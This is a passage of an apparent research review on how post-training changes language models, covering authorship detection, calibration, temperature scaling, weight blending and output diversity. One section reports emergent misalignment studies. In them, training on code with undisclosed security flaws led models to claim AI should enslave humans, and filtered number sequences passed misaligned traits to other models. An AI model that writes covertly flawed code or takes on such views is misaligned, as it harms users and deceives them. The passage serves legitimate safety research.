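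### Judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied these methods to six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, all in German. The chat messages had never been published, so no model could have memorised them. Laubrock gave each text a graded score by comparing the probabilities of "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human) as the next word.

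The measure of success was sensitivity, or d-prime, from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and $z$ converts that chance into standard deviations of a normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d-prime of 0, and 0.76 gives about 1. An AUC of 0.24 gives about −1, meaning the model tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias towards one answer doesn't change d-prime, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged.

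Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with median d-primes of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries, but the models' own answers were often near or below chance. Given the same prompt, the post-trained model did worse than its base in 14 of 18 comparisons (six models, each tested on chats, newspaper segments and summaries). The average change in d-prime was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. A change of that size would take a model that started at chance from ranking 50% of pairs correctly to about 40%.

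This effect was modest and varied a lot. Across three wordings of the prompt it averaged −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons fell under all three. When the question came before the text, two model families improved and the overall decline was no longer statistically significant. Most of the base models were also poor judges to begin with. In 23 of the 36 conditions with the plain prompt, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so users would hardly have noticed the loss. A classifier using only word frequencies did about as well as the probes, so the unused information was ordinary vocabulary and style.

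Still, post-training made the models' answers worse on a task they had the information to do. Most models improved with 16 labelled examples in the prompt, but the post-trained model remained behind its base in all five of Laubrock's comparisons.

Post-training also changed how the models used a stated proportion of AI texts. If the prompt gave that proportion as 80% instead of 20%, an ideal reasoner would raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77. The base models raised them by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this difference arose because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general.

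### Where the change sits

Some developers release saved versions of a model from each stage of post-training, so Laubrock could see at which stage the change happened. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, it happened during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 2's d-prime on the textbook summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage and was −0.44 after preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

Laubrock then stitched the base and fine-tuned versions of these two 32-layer models together. The table gives the d-prime on the summaries.

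| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Base layers below, fine-tuned above | Fine-tuned layers below, base above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (first 8 layers swapped) | −0.50 (first 8) |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (first 16) | −0.48 (first 6) |

The lower part of each hybrid determined its score. If post-training had changed only the last layers, the upper part would have determined it instead. Eight fine-tuned layers were enough to remove the Apertus base model's ability, although the 24 layers above them came from the base model.

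Combining layers from two models also affected the scores in its own right, since −0.50 is far below the score of either Apertus parent. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same models on judging whether assorted factual statements were true, which fine-tuning had barely changed, and the hybrids stayed close to their parents. But the models were good at that task, and scores near chance are easier to disturb. On the chat messages, the early fine-tuned layers were not enough to reproduce the change, which needed 16 layers. The evidence that the early layers produce the change is therefore good for two models on one kind of text and weaker elsewhere.

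Patching gave a clearer result after layer 16, in the middle of the network. Exchanging activations on the text's tokens changed nothing, but exchanging them on the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the full difference. With the base model's activations on those later tokens, fine-tuned Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41, and with the fine-tuned activations there, the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42. This fits the crosscoder finding that much of the chat model's change occurs at the template tokens, although these prompts had no chat template. Patching every token after a layer is the same as stitching there, so the two methods don't independently confirm each other.

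In the layers below the middle, the text tokens accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference in Apertus when their fine-tuned activations were put into the base model, but none of it in OLMo 2.

Probes also suggest that the representation of the text mostly survived. A probe trained on one version of a model and tested on the other lost at most 0.15 on average at the text tokens, compared with 0.7 to 1.9 at the last token in the upper third of the network. But the probes had the highest measurable score in 89% of the tests on summaries and 67% of those on newspaper segments, so a small change would not have shown up. The chats are the better test, and the largest loss on them was 0.16.

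### A judgment that post-training repaired

Laubrock's authorship texts are private, so other researchers can't repeat those experiments. For a public test, Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes distinguished true from false statements perfectly in every base model, with the maximum d-prime of 4.54. Base OLMo 2's answers scored only 0.80, and base Apertus's scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2's answers scored 3.36 and Apertus's scored 4.54.

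Laubrock trained another probe on simple affirmative statements and applied it to the negated ones. It gave the wrong sign in both base models (−1.28 and −1.43), which suggests that the direction for "true" tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". In the fine-tuned models, the same procedure gave 0.69 and 3.05.

This is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. The models had the knowledge, and post-training got them to answer with it. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly, so post-training could not improve their answers, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse.

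But the repair depended on weights in the middle layers, mostly layers 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's activations on the statement tokens into the base model after layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the model couldn't have been using the question to interpret the statement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated sentence. In the other three models that Laubrock traced, the statement tokens' maximum share of the repair ranged from 19% to 45%.

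The answers came to use information that was already there, but the readout of that information began well before the last layers, so it is hard to call this purely a change of format.

### Changing the labels in the training data

The training data may explain why post-training harmed one judgment and repaired the other. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. The search used fixed patterns, so it could have missed unusual phrasings.

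To test the explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of those conversations and, in most conditions, added 1,994 judgments of German news texts. The conditions differed only in the added judgments. Depending on the condition, the labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. In another condition, the model judged the topic of the same texts. The table gives the average d-prime of three runs per condition.

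| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic of the text | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Developer's full fine-tuning | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

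Training on about 2,000 correct labels greatly improved the model's answers about authorship on news and two other kinds of text, although probes could identify authorship equally well before that training. So a small amount of training can bring out information the model already had from pretraining, which again fits the shallow view. Practice at judging texts doesn't explain the gain, since practice at judging topics had almost no effect.

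Training on the same labels made the models worse than chance at judging chat messages. AI-written news differs from human news in ways that do not carry over to chats. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model to detect AI-written news, and it tended to score human-written chats as more AI-like than AI-written ones. Across the 300 chats, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels and 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. The models trained on correct labels had apparently learned to use a signal in the news and then applied it to chats, where it was misleading.

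This is the study's most telling result about separability. Anyone who tested the delta on news, textbooks and newspapers would have judged it a success, and would have found the damage only by testing chats. However, the experiment doesn't show that missing examples caused the original decline. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone left OLMo 2 close to its base model, while its developer's full fine-tuning lowered its scores on newspaper segments and summaries.

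### Narrow training with wide effects

Other experiments have found changes much further from the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. They also asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

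The rates come from a small set of questions, and another copy of GPT-4o judged the answers. The controls are the stronger part of the evidence. Training on secure code produced nothing similar, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depended on the intent the replies implied.

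Under the definition that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used for CLIP, a coding delta should not change answers to other questions, but this one clearly does. It is only a partial analogy for post-training, because the training data were deliberately harmful and GPT-4o was already an assistant. To check whether the effect depends on earlier post-training, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same code. The base model answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a small web application. It gave misaligned answers there too, at a higher rate than its instruction-tuned version, though misaligned answers were sometimes hard to distinguish from insecure code.

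The training data doesn't have to look harmful. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

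### One direction behind many behaviours

Proponents of the low-dimensional view can reasonably reply that if a model already has something like a general direction for harmful behaviour, training it to write insecure code may simply push it along that direction and change everything connected to it. A very small cause would then produce a wide effect.

Some evidence supports this. Betley and colleagues describe work in which other researchers produced emergent misalignment with a weight change built from a single pair of vectors, and reduced it by removing one direction from the activations. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations pushed a Llama model in nearly the same direction. However, the comparison used only the two main axes of variation among the model's values, and directions are more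 likely to match by chance in two dimensions.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adding an honesty direction taken from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. This single direction undid at most about half of the increase, though a better choice than honesty might do more.

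Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether different harmful datasets always produce the same misalignment direction. Earlier work had found cosines mostly above 0.8 between the directions of models trained on different datasets. Li and colleagues found similar agreement between advice datasets, with a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in Olmo 3.1 32B. The cosine between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, about what two unrelated directions would give.

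They then removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction found in that model cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. So a single direction may explain most of the spread of misalignment from one dataset, but no one direction explains it for every dataset.

Li and colleagues propose instead that the spread depends on how the base model represents the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after the training. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They report the layer with the strongest correlation in each case,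 which inflates the figure, but the pattern held across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before the narrow training could predict how aligned the answers would be after it.

This partly supports separability, since an effect that fades with distance is partly local. But the distance is measured in the model's own representation, and it need not match differences in topic. For the advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data regardless of topic. Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues switched the training data between advice and code while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A developer could not use the topic of the training data to predict how widely a delta would affect the model's behavior.

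*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. Narrow training did produce misalignment in its experiments, but the results depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data, and measurements of the weight changes did not reliably predict when misalignment would appear. The paper suggests that some of the effect may come from artifacts of the dataset or the evaluation. If so, the internal change may be shallower than the behaviour implies, which would support the shallow view, but narrow training would still have had a side effect, even if a fragile one.

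Even ordinary post-training seems to move many values at once. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranked 265 values in Olmo 3 7B after each training stage, using its replies to 43,960 queries. Values related to safety rose after supervised fine-tuning on instructions and fell again after preference optimization. Much of this reflected how often the model refused requests, but the values were still related when the researchers rebuilt the test to avoid refusals. When values move together, the change is low-dimensional, and a developer may find it difficult to adjust one value without moving the others.

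## Loss of calibration after post-training

Post-training also affects calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Developers do not aim to make models less calibrated, so if a base model is well calibrated and its post-trained version is not, the loss is a side effect, which counts against the view that post-training is a separable adjustment.

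### Confidence and expected calibration error

For a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is normally the probability it gives to the option it picks. For a short written answer, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average probability of the answer's tokens. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or sample several answers and count how many agree.

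The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60 and gets 22 of them right (0.55). It gives the other 60 with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 45 right (0.75). The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14, and most of it comes from overconfidence in the higher-confidence group.

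The calibration error depends on the choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and a low error doesn't make the confidence useful. If a model got 67 of 100 answers right and gave every answer a confidence of 0.67, its error would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the AUC from Laubrock's study, which here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

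### Why pretraining favours calibration and a correctness reward does not

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models even though calibration is not an explicit objective. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains this through prediction error. If a model assigned 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its error, and training should find this change if it is easy to learn. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such simple improvement is available. The claim that pretraining leaves no such improvements has been only partly proven.

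Their experiments fit the explanation. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled many answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not. Base models also lost calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. Some of an assistant's miscalibration may therefore come from the way it answers rather than from its altered weights.

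A reward for correct answers and a prediction loss favor different probabilities. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. The prediction loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a model that always answers A earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is right only 60% of the time.

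Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, stating that any optimal solution puts all of its probability on a single correct reply. This claim is too strong, because a model that spread its probability over several correct replies would earn the same reward. However, the reward does not discourage a model from putting all of its probability on one.

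A defender of separability could object that the training objective itself rewards overconfidence, so the overconfidence isn't damage to a separate function. This is partly right for reinforcement learning, but a developer who wanted only better answers still gets an overconfident model. The objection also doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective, harms calibration too.

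### Evidence from 2022 to 2026

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported a quick experiment in which a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very miscalibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that RLHF harmed the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports and model cards of nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. They describe this check as an illustration, not a full survey, but the missing figures explain why the detailed evidence comes from open models.

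Tan and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. In all three families, the post-trained model was less well calibrated than its base. The post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.341 (Qwen2.5), 0.173 (Llama 3.1) and 0.212 (OLMo 2), mostly from overconfidence. Qwen2.5's error shrank with size but was still 0.209 at 72 billion parameters.

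In the public OLMo 2 checkpoints, each stage of post-training made calibration worse. The error on TriviaQA was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after preference optimization and 0.212 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so about three quarters of the final error was present after the first stage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same pattern on a different task. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 models to choose options at random with stated probabilities, the distance between the stated and actual distributions (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap) rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after the same three stages.

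An older result partly conflicts with this. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration and that RLHF added no significant further loss. Changes in training recipes since then may fully explain the difference. The recipe certainly affects calibration within supervised fine-tuning. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) tested label smoothing, which assigns a little of the target probability to tokens other than the one in the training text. Label smoothing lowered calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with minimal loss of accuracy.

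Post-training can make a model's calibration much worse while barely changing its average accuracy. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested seven base and instruct pairs on MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 43.6% in the base version to 43.1% in the instruct version, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.45. Gemma 3 12B lost 2.6 points of accuracy while its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

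### Answers presented as the model's own

Most of these comparisons change both the training and the prompt format, because researchers prompt base models with plain text and instruct models through a chat template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects on MMLU by also running the instruct models without the template. Across six pairs of base and instruct models, training alone raised ECE by an average of 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, but in the two Llama 3.1 models the template accounted for about half of the increase.

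Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then presented each of a question's four options either as the assistant's reply or inside the user's message, and asked models how likely that option was to be right. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the option appeared as the assistant's reply, depending on how they asked. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should sum to 100%, but they summed to between 198% and 315% for the assistant's replies and between 135% and 243% for the user's messages. The gap in confidence also appeared on grade-school maths and on questions about common misconceptions, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 it was 8 to 22 points.

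The researchers suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as a sign that the answer is good. This explanation fits the MMLU test only loosely, because the researchers wrote all four options into the reply themselves, so the effect came from labeling the text as the model's. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the miscalibration without changing the weights, so part of the problem depends on format, as the shallow view would predict. But a judgment about whether a fact is true should not depend on the speaker's role, and that role comes from the chat format that post-training introduces. The comparison needs a chat template, so it has no direct counterpart for a base model and can't establish that post-training created the bias.

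### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reasoning models are a harder case because they were already overconfident before the training being studied. Ma and colleagues tested several models on competition maths and found calibration errors above 0.3 in all of them. They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards only a correct final answer. Their tables call the starting model "Base", but they ran it in non-thinking mode, a feature of the post-trained release. The experiment therefore measures a later stage of post-training, not the change from a pretrained model to a post-trained one.

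Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Over five maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and expected calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy moved closer to confidence, which was already too high. Ma and colleagues therefore rely on positive calibration error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

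By the paper's formula, that measure adds up only some of the terms in ECE and so can never exceed it, yet the reported value of 0.362 is larger than the ECE of 0.248. The paper probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, the answers that were still overconfident had become more so, but there may have been fewer of them. When the model stated its confidence in words, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

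The AUROC results are less ambiguous. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for confidence taken from token probabilities, and from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance, for stated confidence. After training, the model solved more problems, but its confidence was a poorer guide to which ones it had solved.

Ma and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict correctness after the fact. It barely improved ECE, and they infer that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations. The test does not establish this, because the classifier used statistics of the generated tokens rather than the activations. A probe on the activations might have done better.

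Their remedy, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, produced a model with an ECE of 0.128 and accuracy about as high as under ordinary RLVR. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise found that training for both calibration and accuracy could improve them together, using the relative probability of two reserved tokens as the confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised training on calibration cut ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 on familiar kinds of problem and from 0.469 to 0.255 on unfamiliar ones, but AUROC on the unfamiliar problems fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Reinforcement learning does not have to harm calibration, but avoiding the harm requires a separate training signal.

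### Dividing the logits by one number

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $\tau$ before the model converts logits to probabilities. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 95%, 5% and 1%. With $\tau = 2.5$, the logits become 2, 0.8 and 0, and the probabilities become 70%, 21% and 9%. The options stay in the same order, so the model's top answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't change. Researchers normally fit $\tau$ on questions with known answers.

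Adjusting a model's temperature is a very shallow repair, since it changes only one number at the very end of the computation. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the RLHF model's calibration on several unrelated tasks, though the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature couldn't undo. Tan and colleagues found that a fitted temperature cut the calibration error of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.023.

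The table gives ECE for the three post-trained models. For the column of base model scores, the researchers ran the base model on the post-trained model's answer and used the probabilities it assigned to that answer's tokens.

| Model and question set | Own confidence | Base model's scores | Linear map | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
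| OLMo 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 0.247 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.171 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.257 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.226 |

Temperature scaling left most of the calibration error in OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 on MMLU. It also transferred poorly between question sets. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one set and applied it to another, the error was on average 0.089 higher than when they fitted it on the set they applied it to. They attributed this to differences in accuracy. If a model is about equally confident on two sets of questions but right much more often on one of them, no single temperature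 can calibrate it on both.

The MMLU failure may reflect the set-up more than the models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities of the option letters on multiple-choice questions, and a temperature fitted with labels reduced the calibration error of the larger Qwen2.5 14B from 0.167 to 0.023. The paper's comparison of layers fits the shallow view less well. Where the base and post-trained Llama 3.1 8B chose the same MMLU answer, their predictions were similar through the layers and only the final confidence was inflated. Where the answers differed, the predictions split sharply at a middle layer. A temperature can lower the confidence in those changed answers, but it can't restore the process that led the base model to different ones.

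In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token instead of using a single one, because the calibration shift after RLHF varied. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

### Mapping the final layer back to the base model

Tan and colleagues' linear map needs no labelled answers. They ran the base and post-trained models on the same questions and replies, and collected the final-layer state of each model, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{post}}$, at every token. They then fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to minimise the squared distance

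$$\lVert W h^{\text{post}} + b - h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2.$$

Passing the mapped state through the base model's output matrix gives probabilities for the reply's tokens, and their average is the confidence. The post-trained model still writes the reply from its own, unmapped states. On TriviaQA, the map cut Llama's error from 0.173 to 0.039, close to the 0.031 from running the whole base model. The map also worked about as well on question sets not used to train it, but the fitted temperature did not.

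Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely remove calibration information, which "remains recoverable via a simple linear transformation". The result supports this conclusion and resembles Laubrock's finding that probes could detect AI-written text when the models could not do so in their own answers. But a linear map is a much larger correction than a temperature, which is a single number. Llama's final state has 4,096 numbers, so $W$ has nearly 17 million. The repair also uses the base model's states as a target and its output matrix as a readout.

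The base model is not always a good standard either. The base Llama model's scores still had errors of 0.246 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 0.296 on SQuAD. These were roughly half the errors of the post-trained model's own confidence, but far above the errors with a fitted temperature. Some of the base model's error may arise because it was judging answers that another model wrote.

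### Blending the base and instruct weights

Hu and colleagues corrected calibration by changing the weights instead of the output. They blended each base model with its instruct version at a strength $\lambda$, where 0 is the base model and 1 is the instruct model. This is close to adding only part of the weight delta, although their main results interpolate along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 12B. ToxiGen tests whether a model avoids toxic text, and higher scores are safer.

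| Strength $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An equal blend of the base and instruct models removed about half of the calibration error and was more accurate than either model. Hu and colleagues found similar gains in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, a blend at 0.9 kept the instruct model's accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and cut the calibration error there from 0.198 to 0.074. These results fit the view that post-training is an adjustable addition, and the error in Gemma does grow additively, by about 0.045 for each 0.1 step from the base model up to 0.9.

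But blending reduces everything that post-training added, at different rates. At half strength, Gemma kept 49% of its gain in instruction following and essentially none of its gain on ToxiGen. At 0.9 strength, it kept 98% of the gain in instruction following and 80% of the added calibration error, but lost about two thirds of the safety gain. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat throughout. Hu and colleagues note that no blend was less safe than the public base model, but they advise thorough safety testing before using one.

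As with the chat vector of Huang and colleagues, scaling down the whole change reduced safety along with the unwanted effect. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not try, using different strengths for different layers. That would be a fairer test of whether a developer could remove the overconfidence without changing anything else.

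## Loss of variety in outputs after post-training

A model that puts too much probability on one answer is overconfident, and it also repeats itself. If a user asks a post-trained model for a short story sixteen times, the stories will usually resemble one another more than sixteen stories from its base model would. Researchers call this loss of variety among outputs for the same prompt mode collapse, or diversity collapse. Like the loss of calibration, it looks like a side effect that a separable change should not have. But much of a base model's variety is worthless, such as wrong answers and changes of subject, which post-training is meant to remove.

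### Two measures of variety

Counting distinct words is a poor test, because a model can tell the same story in many different words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared meanings instead. They used a separate model to turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For $K$ outputs with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, each scaled to length 1, the mean embedding distance is

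$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

It is near 0 if all the outputs mean the same thing and near 1 if they have nothing in common.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct outputs there are. Researchers put the cosines in a $K \times K$ matrix, divide it by $K$, and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

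The Vendi score of $K$ outputs is 1 if they are identical and $K$ if they are all unrelated. If a model writes eight copies of a story about a dragon and eight of an unrelated story about a sailor, 64 of the 120 pairs are unrelated, the mean distance is 0.53, and the Vendi score is 2. With fifteen copies of the dragon story and one of the sailor story, the mean distance falls to 0.125 and the Vendi score to 1.26. Both measures use the same embeddings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

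### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and 12 post-trained versions of it. Three of the 12 belong to the Think lineage, which reasons in writing before it answers, and three to the Instruct lineage, which answers directly. Both lineages went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, each with a different reward or length of training. The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions, and removed any written reasoning before measuring variety.

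The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On maths problems it was 1.3 to 1.8, meaning that sixteen answers had less variety than two completely different ones.

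Meanwhile, the variety of wording stayed the same or rose. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This counts against the idea that post-training mostly settles style, since the content narrowed while the style stayed varied. Some of the rise may be only because base models often repeat phrases within a single long output.

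Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training data. The Think lineage learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, while the Instruct data came from more sources. The comparison is confounded, however, because the Instruct lineage started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning. That model had lost 62% of the base variety, and further fine-tuning on broader data restored some of it, leaving a net loss of 38%. The recovery fits the shallow view, although the variety could also have come from the new data.

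The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because training changed them so little. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. However, one coding variant, trained for longer, raised the share of correct HumanEval attempts from 1.6% to 66.5%, and the distance between its outputs there was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. So a large gain in accuracy does not always reduce variety, at least when researchers count wrong outputs as well as right ones.

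### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the loss in variety came from removing errors. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety across all sixteen outputs and across only the correct ones. If post-training only removed errors, variety among the correct answers would stay the same.

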